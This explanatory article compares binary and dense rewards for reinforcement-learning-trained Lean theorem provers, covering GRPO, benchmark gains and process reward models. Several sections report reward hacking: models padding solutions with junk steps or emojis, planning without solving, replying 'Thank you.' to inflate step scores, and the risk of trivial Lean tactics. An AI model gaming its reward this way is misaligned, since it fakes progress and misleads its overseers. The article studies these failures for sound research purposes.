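# Dense and binary rewards in reinforcement-learning-trained theorem provers: what the comparisons show

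## How a Lean prover is trained and where its reward comes from

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Many provers are now language models that write their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A Lean proof is code, and Lean checks mechanically whether it proves the theorem. Developers usually finish training these models with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a theorem, a program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

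Lean can check a proof without human help, so the obvious reward is 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for anything else. This is called a binary reward, or outcome reward. Lean also returns more detailed information, which some developers have used to build dense rewards that, for example, give credit for separate steps or a penalty whose size depends on how a proof fails. Developers disagree about whether the extra information makes a better prover.

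### A proof in four tactics

Take the statement that "p and q" implies "q and p". In Lean, with a proof, it reads:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

The top line states the theorem. Each line below it is a tactic, a command that changes or closes the current goal. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the assumptions available for proving it.

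| Tactic | What it does | Goals left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | assumes "p and q" and names the assumption h | q ∧ p |
| `constructor` | splits the goal into its two halves | q, and p |
| `exact h.2` | closes the goal q with the second half of h | p |
| `exact h.1` | closes the goal p with the first half of h | none |

Lean keeps a record much like this table. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) extracted from it the position of each tactic in the code and the goals before and after it. Lean also reports problems in messages, each with a severity, a text and a place in the source. If the last line were `exact h.2` again, Lean would accept the first three tactics and report a type mismatch at the fourth, because `h.2` proves q and the goal is p. The messages can be quite informative. A sample in *OProver* (2026) gives the type Lean found and the type it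 expected, and for a failed arithmetic tactic it lists the assumptions and the goal at the point of failure.

If the last line is deleted instead, the three remaining tactics all run without error, but the goal p is still open and Lean rejects the proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) calls a tactic locally sound if it raises no error, and a proof complete if the whole sequence of tactics closes every goal. Local soundness is a weak property. For example, when the task is to prove "p or q" from the assumption q, Lean accepts the tactic `left`, which commits the proof to the p side, even though p doesn't follow from q.

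A second gap lies between the tactics and the kernel, the small core of Lean that makes the final check on the proof object built from them. The prover in *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) applied tactics one at a time through a REPL, a program that holds a Lean process open and answers each command as it arrives. The initial version did not send the result of each tactic to the kernel, and its search returned 12 incorrect proofs on the validation half of a standard benchmark. One was a four-tactic proof of a true theorem. The REPL accepted it, but ordinary Lean rejected it with the error "don't know how to synthesize placeholder" because part of the proof was missing.

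Kripner and Straka now have the kernel check each new fragment as a tactic produces it, and they verify every finished proof again as standalone Lean code. The prover in *Aristotle* (2025) has a similar final step, which also checks which axioms (unproved assumptions) the proof relies on. Strictly, then, "Lean accepts the proof" means that the complete file passes, and a binary reward is only as reliable as that check.

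### Whole proofs and single tactics

Some provers generate an entire proof and submit it to Lean once. Others generate one tactic at a time. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new goals, and the model then generates the next tactic, usually inside a search that explores several continuations.

Whole-proof generation needs few calls to Lean, and any language model can do it without special machinery. But as Xin and colleagues describe it, the model never sees the goals its tactics produce. It has to infer them while writing, and one wrong inference can spoil the rest of the proof. A step prover works from the true goals at every point, and in the search that Kripner and Straka use, Lean executes each proposed tactic immediately and the search discards the invalid ones. This difference matters for rewards because Lean's feedback on single tactics already guides a step prover's search, while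 a whole-proof model gets no such feedback as it writes. Unless developers supply that feedback in some other way, it can reach the model only through training.

### The training pipeline

Reinforcement learning comes last, because a model that never produces a valid proof never earns a reward. Xin and colleagues started from a model already strong in mathematics and trained it further on code and formal languages. They then fine-tuned it on 9.6 million sequences of Lean code, a supervised step in which the model learns to reproduce existing proofs. Some of those sequences came from expert iteration, in which a model attempts theorems, Lean checks the attempts, and the successful proofs join the training data for the next model.

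Reinforcement learning began after fine-tuning, on about 4,500 theorems and with a reward of 1 or 0. Xin and colleagues call this binary reward accurate but sparse. To reduce the sparsity, they chose theorems that the fine-tuned model could prove sometimes but not reliably. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used the same method at a much larger scale. Its model has 671 billion parameters and made 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems per iteration, which gave Lean 8,192 proofs to check.

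Kripner and Straka's step prover is far smaller, at one billion parameters, but was trained in a similar way. It learned first from general mathematical text and code, then from 258,000 single proof steps from Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. It then repeatedly attempted theorems and learned from the proofs it found. Failed searches added nothing to the stored proofs used for this training.

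### From the reward to the update

Between the reward and the change in the model stands an algorithm, and for whole-proof provers it is very often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one theorem the model samples a group of G proofs, where G is the group size: 32 for Xin and colleagues, only 4 for Kim and Yun. Each proof i gets a reward r_i. Writing μ for the mean of the group's rewards and σ for their standard deviation, the algorithm converts r_i into an advantage:

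$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training raises or lowers the probability of each token (a word or fragment of code) according to a signed number called the advantage. In the standard form, every token of a proof has the same advantage. To limit the size of each update, the algorithm clips the effect of any large change in a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference model.

Take a group of four proofs of which Lean verifies one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The population variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The verified proof gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by three instead of four, gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

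The rarer an outcome is within a group, the larger its advantage in absolute value. With three verified proofs out of four, each success gets +0.58 and the lone failure gets −1.73. With one success among 32, the success gets about +5.57 and each failure gets about −0.18. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of the method's trade-offs, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all four proofs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

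If the faulty proof above, with its wrong last line, is in the group of four, all its tokens get −0.58, even though its first three tactics are exactly those of the correct proof. The verified proof in the same group gets +1.73 on every token, including those in any pointless tactic. Over many groups these errors should partly cancel, because good opening lines will appear more often in proofs that succeed. Advocates of binary and dense rewards disagree about how quickly the errors cancel and whether a more precise signal is worth the extra effort.

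### What a reward can distinguish

A binary reward only separates success from failure, so a faulty proof and a page of gibberish both earn 0. Any reward that makes further distinctions is dense, and there are several it could make.

A reward that distinguishes the steps within one proof is a process reward. Kim and Yun use Lean's verdict on each step. No such checker exists for ordinary mathematical prose, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses a process reward model, a neural network trained to score the steps of a solution. In this version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones, so training can make some parts of an answer more likely and other parts less likely.

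A reward can also grade failures, so that a proof with one bad line at the end is penalized less than one that goes wrong at the start. Kim and Yun's scheme does this too, by giving the tactics before the first error in a failed proof a smaller penalty than the rest. It gives every tactic in every verified proof the same score.

Successful proofs also differ, but a binary reward is the same for all of them. Kripner and Straka's prover found a 30-tactic proof of an identity about complex numbers, and a pruning program cut that proof to three tactics. Kripner and Straka use a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the proof drawn as a tree, so shallower proofs score higher. If depth counts the tactics along the longest branch, the four-tactic proof above earns −3, because its two `exact` lines lie on separate branches.

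Developers can combine these. Ren and colleagues kept the binary reward as the main signal and, early in training, added a penalty for proofs whose structure departed from the model's own plan. Such an extra term is called an auxiliary reward.

### Measuring the result

The usual measure of a prover is pass@k, the share of a benchmark's theorems for which Lean accepts at least one of k sampled proofs. It rises with k, sometimes by a lot. Ren and colleagues' largest model went from 82.4% at k = 32 to 88.9% at k = 8,192, so comparing two pass rates is of little use unless k is the same.

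Two small benchmarks recur in the comparisons. MiniF2F-test has 244 theorems at the level of school competitions, and ProofNet-test has 186 from undergraduate textbooks. One theorem changes the score by about 0.4 percentage points on MiniF2F-test and 0.5 on ProofNet-test. Developers have also used corrected versions of MiniF2F and different releases of Lean, which makes results even harder to compare between papers. The strongest systems now solve nearly all of MiniF2F. Kripner and Straka cite 99.6% for Seed-Prover, a large prover that makes heavy use of Lean's feedback. MiniF2F is still useful for comparing models small enough for researchers to try several rewards on.

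Xin and colleagues measured their model after each stage of training. At pass@128 on MiniF2F-test, the base model reached 29.7%, supervised fine-tuning raised this to 50.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. On ProofNet-test, the same stages gave 9.7%, 15.9% and 18.2%. The figures for the two later stages are for the mode in which the model reasons in words before each step. Reinforcement learning therefore added about three theorems on MiniF2F-test and four on ProofNet-test. Changing the reward within that stage may well have a smaller effect, which experiments that compare rewards have to be able to detect.

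A prover can raise its reward without getting better at the task the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking or reward exploitation. If a developer rewarded each tactic that Lean accepts, a model could earn more reward by adding harmless tactics that prove nothing. The binary reward is harder to exploit, though the 12 incorrect proofs in *NanoProof* show that a checker can also have flaws. In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) say this danger grows as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

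Developers of provers disagree on three questions. The first is whether a denser reward raises pass rates. Kim and Yun report that it does in most of their settings, while Xin and colleagues trained on the binary reward alone. The second is whether a denser reward makes training more stable, or whether choosing theorems carefully would work as well. The third is whether each distinction added to the reward gives the model another way to score without proving the theorem.

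## The case for rewarding only a verified proof

When developers train a language model to converse or write prose, the reward usually comes from a second neural network trained to predict human judgments. Its score only estimates the quality the developers want, and Yang and colleagues describe such scores as proxies for the intended objective. Xin and colleagues argue that a prover has a significant advantage because Lean can verify its work rigorously.

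Checking a proof in Lean also takes little compute. Numina and Moonshot AI ran Lean on 640 processor cores while training their prover, Kimina-Prover, and *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) reports that this checking was not the bottleneck. But this is a better argument against learned reward models than against dense rewards in general, since a run of Lean can also provide information for a dense reward. Xin and colleagues used the goals that Lean recorded around each tactic to teach the model to predict goals, and the position of the first error to help decide where a search should cut off a failed proof and resume, but they used neither in the reward.

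A second argument is that a binary reward directly measures what developers want, which is verified proofs. If the reward is 1 for a verified proof and 0 otherwise, a model's average reward on a theorem is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Unless the checker has a flaw, the model can raise that average only by proving theorems more often. With any other reward, someone has to show that higher scores go with more proofs.

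The binary reward also lets the model prove a theorem in any way that Lean accepts. The four-tactic proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" can be shortened by replacing the last three tactics with `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. Lean accepts both versions, and both earn 1. A reward for reducing the number of open goals would give nothing for `constructor` in the longer proof, because that tactic turns one goal into two, even though splitting the goal is a good way to proceed. Developers who score intermediate steps have to decide in advance what counts as progress, and a good proof may not fit their definition. The drawback of the binary reward is that a failed proof gives the model no information about which of its steps were sound.

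### What each system rewarded

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 was trained with a reward of 1 or 0 and no further terms, which Xin and colleagues call a "straightforward approach". In the mode where it reasons in words, the model writes its reasoning as comments in the Lean code. Lean ignores comments, so the reasoning could affect the reward only by changing the proof.

Ren and colleagues kept the same reward values for the main reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, adding only a penalty, early in training, for proofs that departed from the model's plan. They also raised the limit on proof length sixteenfold, to 32,768 tokens. They trained their largest model this way and then put a 7-billion-parameter version through the same stage.

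In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a positive reward for a verified proof and a negative one for a proof with a critical error, such as a type mismatch, an infinite loop or an unsolved goal. They ignored Lean's warnings about redundant steps as long as the proof passed. Under GRPO, a negative reward for failure has the same effect as a reward of 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so any two reward values give the same result as long as success earns the higher one. For example, if Lean verifies one proof in a group of four, rewards of +1 and −1 have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.866. The success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0.

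The Kimina systems attach conditions to the reward for a verified proof. For *Kimina-Prover Preview*, the team sampled 8 attempts at each of 1,000 problems and gave 1 for a verified proof and 0 otherwise. The model writes its reasoning as a mixture of ordinary language and blocks of Lean tactics. To earn the reward, an answer also needed at least one such block, and the blocks had to cover 60% of the final code. Later that year, *Kimina-Prover* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) added a search that uses reinforcement learning at test time. A companion article, Numina's *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025), describes a simplified version of the training system and lists the stricter conditions in the full one.

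In the simplified version, a malformed answer earns 0 even if its proof is valid. The full system also rejects answers with repetitive reasoning, too few tactic blocks, too many comments or too little overlap between the reasoning and the final code, and it penalizes unnecessary length. Numina credits this filtering with more stable training and cleaner reasoning, but reports no results from training without it.

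These conditions complicate the argument about freedom, because they let the model choose any proof but restrict how it arrives at one. Strictly speaking, the filter makes the reward dense, because it separates accepted proofs in the right format from accepted proofs in the wrong one. But most of the dispute over dense rewards concerns partial credit for failed proofs, and the filter gives none.

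*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead used a format reward of about 0.2 alongside a success-or-failure reward of about 1.0. If the total reward is their sum, a well-formatted failure scores slightly higher than a malformed one, even if its mathematics is no better.

### How much binary training adds

Several of these teams measured their models before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives their pass@32 scores on MiniF2F-test and the change as a number of theorems out of 244.

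| Experiment | Starting model | Before | After | Theorems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, supervised | 48.2% | 50.0% | about 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | the same model after more supervised training | 54.9% | 56.6% | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Goedel-Prover after more supervised training | 58.2% | 59.8% | 4 |
| Ji and colleagues, ordinary RL | Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 63.1% | 65.5% | 6 |
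| Ji and colleagues, ordinary RL | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 0 |
| Numina | Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B | 72.95% | 76.23% | 8 |
| Numina | Kimina-Prover-Distill-0.6B | 68.85% | 71.30% | 6 |

The runs in the first three rows started from models trained only by supervised learning. The starting models in the other four had each been distilled, meaning trained on a larger prover's output, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had also already been through reinforcement learning. Numina's runs also trained the model to repair proofs, with half of the training samples giving it a failed proof and Lean's error message. Numina's introduction gives 76.63% for the larger model, but its results table gives 76.23%, a difference of about one theorem.

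The gains are small, and most are reported without any measure of random variation. Xin and colleagues do report standard deviations at pass@32, 0.6 points before reinforcement learning and 0.5 after, so their gain of 1.8 points is probably real. The gain persists when the model gets more attempts, at 1.2 points for pass@128 and 1.6 for pass@3200. They interpret this as an improvement in the model's ability, and cite evidence that in ordinary-language mathematics, by contrast, reinforcement learning mainly brings out correct answers the model could already produce.

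On this benchmark, training with binary rewards raised scores about as much as quadrupling the number of attempts. The supervised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scores 50.4% with 128 attempts, slightly more than the reinforcement-trained model scores with 32. The two models of Zhang and colleagues show nearly the same pattern. They reach 56.7% and 59.4% with 128 attempts before reinforcement learning, and 56.6% and 59.8% with 32 attempts afterwards. The training is therefore useful for anyone who has to pay for the attempts.

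Part of the explanation may be a mismatch between the reward and the benchmark. The reward measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while pass@32 counts a theorem as solved if any of 32 attempts does. If a model proves a theorem in a quarter of its attempts, the chance that 32 independent attempts all fail is 0.75³², or about 1 in 10,000. Raising the success rate to three quarters would therefore barely change the model's pass@32 score. Zhang and colleagues trained on theorems that their model had proved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts. A better success rate on theorems like these raises pass@32 only if it carries over to harder ones.

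Ji and colleagues suggest that one row shows no gain because the earlier reinforcement learning had already brought out most of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's ability. The model also solved very few additional theorems when they raised the number of attempts from 32 to 128, so further training had little to build on.

Ji and colleagues also used Lean's detailed feedback without changing the reward. In their main method, the model writes a proof, sees Lean's error message and then tries to correct the proof. With the same algorithm and reward as in the ordinary runs, this raised the two models to 68.4% and 76.6%, gains of 5.3 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit came from the chance to correct the proof. When they counted only the first proof in each answer, the scores were 64.7% and 75.4%, slightly below the results of ordinary reinforcement learning. The feedback helped the model fix its mistakes,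 but there is no sign that it taught the model to make fewer of them. The result still helps the case for the binary reward, because it shows that a prover can benefit from Lean's messages as input even when the reward ignores them.

### Who compared rewards and who chose one

The popularity of binary rewards is weak evidence that they work better, because little in the published record suggests that the strongest teams tried the alternatives and gave them up.

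Xin and colleagues explain why they chose the binary reward but don't report testing another. The main text of *Kimina-Prover Preview* doesn't compare it with a denser reward, and neither does Numina's article. Zhang and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that computes the update differently, but they used the same reward for both, and training went similarly.

These choices were not independent either. Zhang and colleagues write that they continue with the approach of Xin and colleagues because they too generate whole proofs. Ren and colleagues follow what they call the standard objective for reasoning models, and cite DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model from their own company. Kimina-Prover builds on the training pipeline of Kimi k1.5, another general reasoning model, according to the abstract of a talk in HKUST's *Kimina-Prover*. The abstract also lists as an advantage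 that the model needs neither tree search nor a value function, which estimates how promising a partial solution is. Simplicity is a sound engineering reason to adopt a method, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are worse. Several teams inheriting one recipe is also weaker evidence for it than if each team had arrived at it separately.

Ji and colleagues argue that training with 8 to 32 attempts per theorem needs an exceptionally capable model, because the attempts have to include some successes as well as failures. They point out that *Kimina-Prover Preview* started from a 72-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from one with 671 billion, and they doubt that models of around 7 billion can generally meet the requirement. A simple calculation supports their argument. If a model proves a theorem once in 50 attempts, a group of 8 contains at least one success about 15% of the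 time, and a group of 32 about 48% of the time. With a binary reward, a group with no successes gives the model nothing to learn from. A binary reward may therefore suit a very strong model but be a poor choice for a small one.

High scores are also weak evidence about the reward, because so much else contributes to them. When Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 more supervised training, its pass@32 rose from 48.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning then added 1.7 points, about a quarter as much. The success of the large provers shows that a binary reward is enough to train an excellent prover when the rest of the system is good, but another reward might have trained a better one.

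The labels in the literature are not always reliable. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) sorts provers by whether they learn from outcome or process rewards. It lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2 under process rewards, although Ren and colleagues used binary feedback as their primary signal. Counting the systems under each heading would therefore give a wrong estimate of how common binary rewards are.

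Two of the teams compared rewards directly. Kim and Yun tested credit for individual tactics against a binary reward. Ji and colleagues tested three additions to their binary reward, based on the number of tactics in a proof, how powerful those tactics are, and how far each tactic reduces the number of open goals. Adding the first gave a slightly higher pass@32 score than the binary reward alone, and adding either of the others gave a slightly lower one. Ji and colleagues concluded that the binary reward was sufficient.

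Ji and colleagues tried and dropped the closest thing here to a dense reward, but their experiment did not test the main question, which is whether a model can learn from the good steps in a failed proof. All three additions apply only to proofs that Lean has accepted, and every failed proof still gets the same score. The experiment therefore tested only whether it helps to prefer some successful proofs over others. Ji and colleagues still list finer-grained rewards among the directions they think worth exploring.

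## Why reasoning-model developers turned away from process rewards

Prover teams borrowed their training recipes from DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, general reasoning models that work through a problem in ordinary language and end with an answer that a program can compare with the known one. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) cites both models as evidence that rewarding correct answers can produce strong reasoning.

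Developers of reasoning models could also use process reward models (PRMs), neural networks that score each step of a solution. DeepSeek's researchers tried PRMs, abandoned them and published their reasons. Those reasons apply to provers only if they still hold when Lean judges the steps instead of a neural network.

### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. The researchers used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, either for steps or for whole answers. Trained with this reward, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that skipped supervised fine-tuning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition.

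An appendix on unsuccessful attempts lists three objections to process reward models (PRMs). First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a neural scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the pipeline.

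The researchers give no numbers to support these objections. They write that in their experiments the advantages of PRMs were limited compared with the extra computation, but they do not report pass rates with and without a PRM. They also say that their failure does not prove the method can't work, and that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

They do plot one case of reward hacking, in which the reward rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls. But that reward model scored helpfulness, and the team had trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that needed no special reasoning. The plot is good evidence that a model can exploit a learned scorer over a long run, but it provides little evidence about how quickly or how badly a PRM would fail.

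DeepSeek still used preference models, a form of learned reward, for general conversation in the final reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. It limited them to the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because the researchers found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this was feasible only because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

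### Credit for needless steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of adding step scores to the reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. PPO is an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate how well an answer is going.

They also had to train a process reward model (PRM), which required labelled steps. A larger model wrote eight continuations from each step of a sampled solution, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. The table gives the accuracy for each reward when the model always picks its most probable next token.

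| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer plus a learned score for the whole answer | 30.57% |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

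Adding raw step scores made the model far worse than before training. Gao and colleagues report the 11.16% accuracy from the first of five passes through the data because accuracy fell further after that. Adding the learned score for whole answers made no difference, presumably because the reward already included whether the answer was correct.

The model failed because it learned to write more steps. In one sample, which answers a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the opening steps are sensible and score between 0.93 and 0.98. The model then adds steps consisting of a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. The PRM scored these between 0.12 and 0.20, so it did rate them as poor. But the reward was the sum of all the scores, so each pointless step still increased it. The total reached 146.42, while a correct answer was worth 5 in the training configuration. The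 total also rose when Gao and colleagues inserted copies of an intermediate step into correct solutions.

Clip and Delta are their two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so most steps earn nothing and only bad steps lose. Delta pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing from the PRM, because the verdict on the answer already covers it. If a solution has K steps with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the total is

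$$(s_1 - s_2) + (s_2 - s_3) + \dots + (s_{K-2} - s_{K-1}) + s_{K-1} = s_1$$

Everything after the first score cancels, so extra steps cannot raise the total.

With both remedies in place, the step scores helped a little. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Relative to training on correct answers alone, accuracy changed by −0.42 to +0.86 points. When the models sampled their answers at random, all six improved, by 0.41 to 1.84 points, but at pass@16 the changes ranged from −0.18 to +0.44 points. Developers usually judge provers at pass@32 or higher, where a benefit that appears mainly in single attempts could easily disappear.

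### Credit for planning without solving

A model can also exploit step scores without padding its answers. Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The PRM was strong for its time. It averaged 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution, and the previous best was 56.5.

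Reinforcement learning usually credits a reasoning step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. With this rule, both of their runs that used step scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, below the starting model's 39.5.

Suppose, for example, that a response opens with two planning steps that score +0.9 each, followed by two calculation steps with mistakes that score −0.5 and −0.3. The sums of the scores from each step onward are +1.0, +0.1, −0.8 and −0.3. Training on these sums makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely. With enough repetition, the model learns to plan and never solve anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed.

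They replaced the sum with the minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive zero. The credits in the example become −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, so no step in the failed response receives positive credit. In practice they approximate this by weighting low scores heavily, which needs no other change to the training code.

With the minimum rule, they compared three rewards on three models. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks. For the last column, each model received step scores on all of the roughly 8,000 training problems but a verdict on the answer for only about 800.

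| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

On a 500-problem subset of MATH, the runs that used step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the run that rewarded only correct answers.

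Nearly all of the five-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5, a difference of nine of its 40 problems. On AIME 2024, the combined reward did slightly worse. The gains for the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are spread more evenly across benchmarks. All of these figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they don't reflect any later drop in performance.

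In the runs trained on step scores alone, the share of correct answers dropped sharply around training step 270 while the PRM's scores kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments without a verdict on the final answer. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. A PRM scores each step without access to what follows, so its scores did not reflect that the solution ended there. Adding the verdict for a tenth of the problems largely prevented this.

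Checking the final answer does not fully protect training either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores but kept the verdicts on the answer. At step 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward helped little, because the model began to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed. Numina's filter, which rejects valid proofs whose reasoning is repetitive, addresses a similar weakness in a prover.

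### Step rewards that worked

PRIME, a training method from 2025, doesn't need labels for individual steps. According to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), it starts with a reward model trained only on whether final answers are right, then derives a reward for every token from log-likelihood ratios, which compare the probabilities two models assign to the same text. Training uses these rewards directly to update the model. Cheng and colleagues list a PRIME model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B at an average of 48.9, against 48.3 for their own model, which was rewarded only for correct answers. The two models were trained with different recipes, so the 0.6-point difference can't be attributed to the reward. Cheng and colleagues also note that methods like PRIME still rely heavily on known answers.

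*Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead proposes rewarding each step by the change in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer, as measured with a different model from the one in training. If the probability is 40% before a step and 70% after it, the reward is 0.3. A true but pointless step barely changes the probability, so its reward is about zero. The rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so padding does not increase the total.

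The paper reports that search guided by such scores was more than 8% more accurate than search guided by learned scores for whole answers, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. That result concerns choosing among candidate solutions at test time, which DeepSeek's researchers also considered a strength of PRMs. It does not show how such scores compare with a binary reward in training.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), largely from Tencent AI Lab, still describes current reinforcement-learning methods as mostly relying on binary rewards. Liu and colleagues regard the raw step scores from a process reward model (PRM) as too biased to maximise, and use the PRM only to find the first wrong step in a failed solution. The steps before that error are the good prefix.

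Among 3,000 failed solutions, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and this correct prefix made up 34% of the solution on average. The model then attempted each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times and continued 32 times from each correct prefix. On eight problems, all 32 original attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. This suggests that the prefixes helped, but a problem with 32 failures could receive up to 1,024 continuations, and some of the eight might have been solved by that many fresh attempts.

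A correct solution earns the usual reward of 1. A failed solution earns a smaller reward, α, for all or part of its good prefix and nothing for the rest. The method subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

If all four solutions in a group fail but one has a good prefix covering half its tokens, then with α set to 0.4, that solution's average reward per token is 0.2 and the group mean is 0.05. The tokens in the prefix get an advantage of +0.35 and all other tokens get −0.05. Under a binary reward, every advantage in this group would be zero.

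For stronger starting models, they also keep the advantage of a good prefix from falling below zero. Otherwise, a good prefix in a group with many successes could lose probability, because the group's mean could exceed α.

Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simplified tree of reasoning steps in which correct paths are rare. For a tree H steps deep, learning a near-optimal policy takes at least on the order of 2ᴴ/H samples with a binary reward and at most on the order of H with the prefix reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. At 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples versus 20. The gain would presumably be much smaller with a PRM that often puts the error in the wrong place. They also report that, in experiments on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method consistently beat both the binary reward and earlier ways of using a PRM, at pass@1 and at higher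 k.

### Which objections apply to a prover

These experiments trained models to solve problems in ordinary language, so any conclusion about Lean is an inference. Some of DeepSeek's objections apply to Lean better than others.

The difficulty of defining a step mostly disappears in Lean, because a proof is already divided into tactics. But tactics can vary greatly in size. One `exact` line can do the work of three tactics, so a reward per tactic would treat the same argument differently depending on how the model wrote it. Many provers now also reason at length in ordinary language before or between blocks of Lean. Lean doesn't check that text, so steps remain hard to define for what may be most of the model's output.

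Steps are easier to judge in Lean than in prose. A leading process reward model scored only 57.5 out of 100 at finding the first error in prose, whereas Lean automatically finds the first tactic that raises an error, without human labels. The remaining difficulty is that a locally sound tactic can still make the proof impossible to complete.

When a model uses `left` to prove "p or q" from q, Lean accepts the tactic because it is legal, and reports an error only at the next tactic, where the model tries to use q to prove p. If a developer applied the good-prefix rule to Lean's messages, `left` would earn credit and the error would be marked one line too late. The labelling method that Gao and colleagues used would probably get this right, because it labels a step by whether continuations from it finish the proof, and none of the eight after `left` could.

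Liu and colleagues found that rewarding only part of the good prefix can work better than rewarding all of it. That might help in Lean too, since the tactic just before an error is a likely place for the real mistake. But a mistaken `left` can come many lines before the error it causes.

One form of reward hacking in a prover is fooling the scorer about whether a step is valid, and Lean is much harder to fool than a neural network. Lean would reject "Thank you." as a step because it is not a tactic. The checking software can still have flaws, as the incorrect proofs in *NanoProof* showed, but developers can fix them without training a new model.

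The other problem is that a model can collect credit for valid steps that achieve nothing, and Lean does not prevent this. The line `have h1 : True := trivial` proves the statement "True" and adds it to the assumptions. Lean accepts it anywhere in a proof, any number of times. If each accepted tactic earned a fixed amount and the reward were the sum, ten such lines would earn as much as ten good ones. In this respect Lean is easier to exploit than the PRM of Gao and colleagues, which at least gave junk steps low scores. Kim and Yun's reward for separate tactics therefore needs some protection against padding, however reliable Lean's verdicts are.

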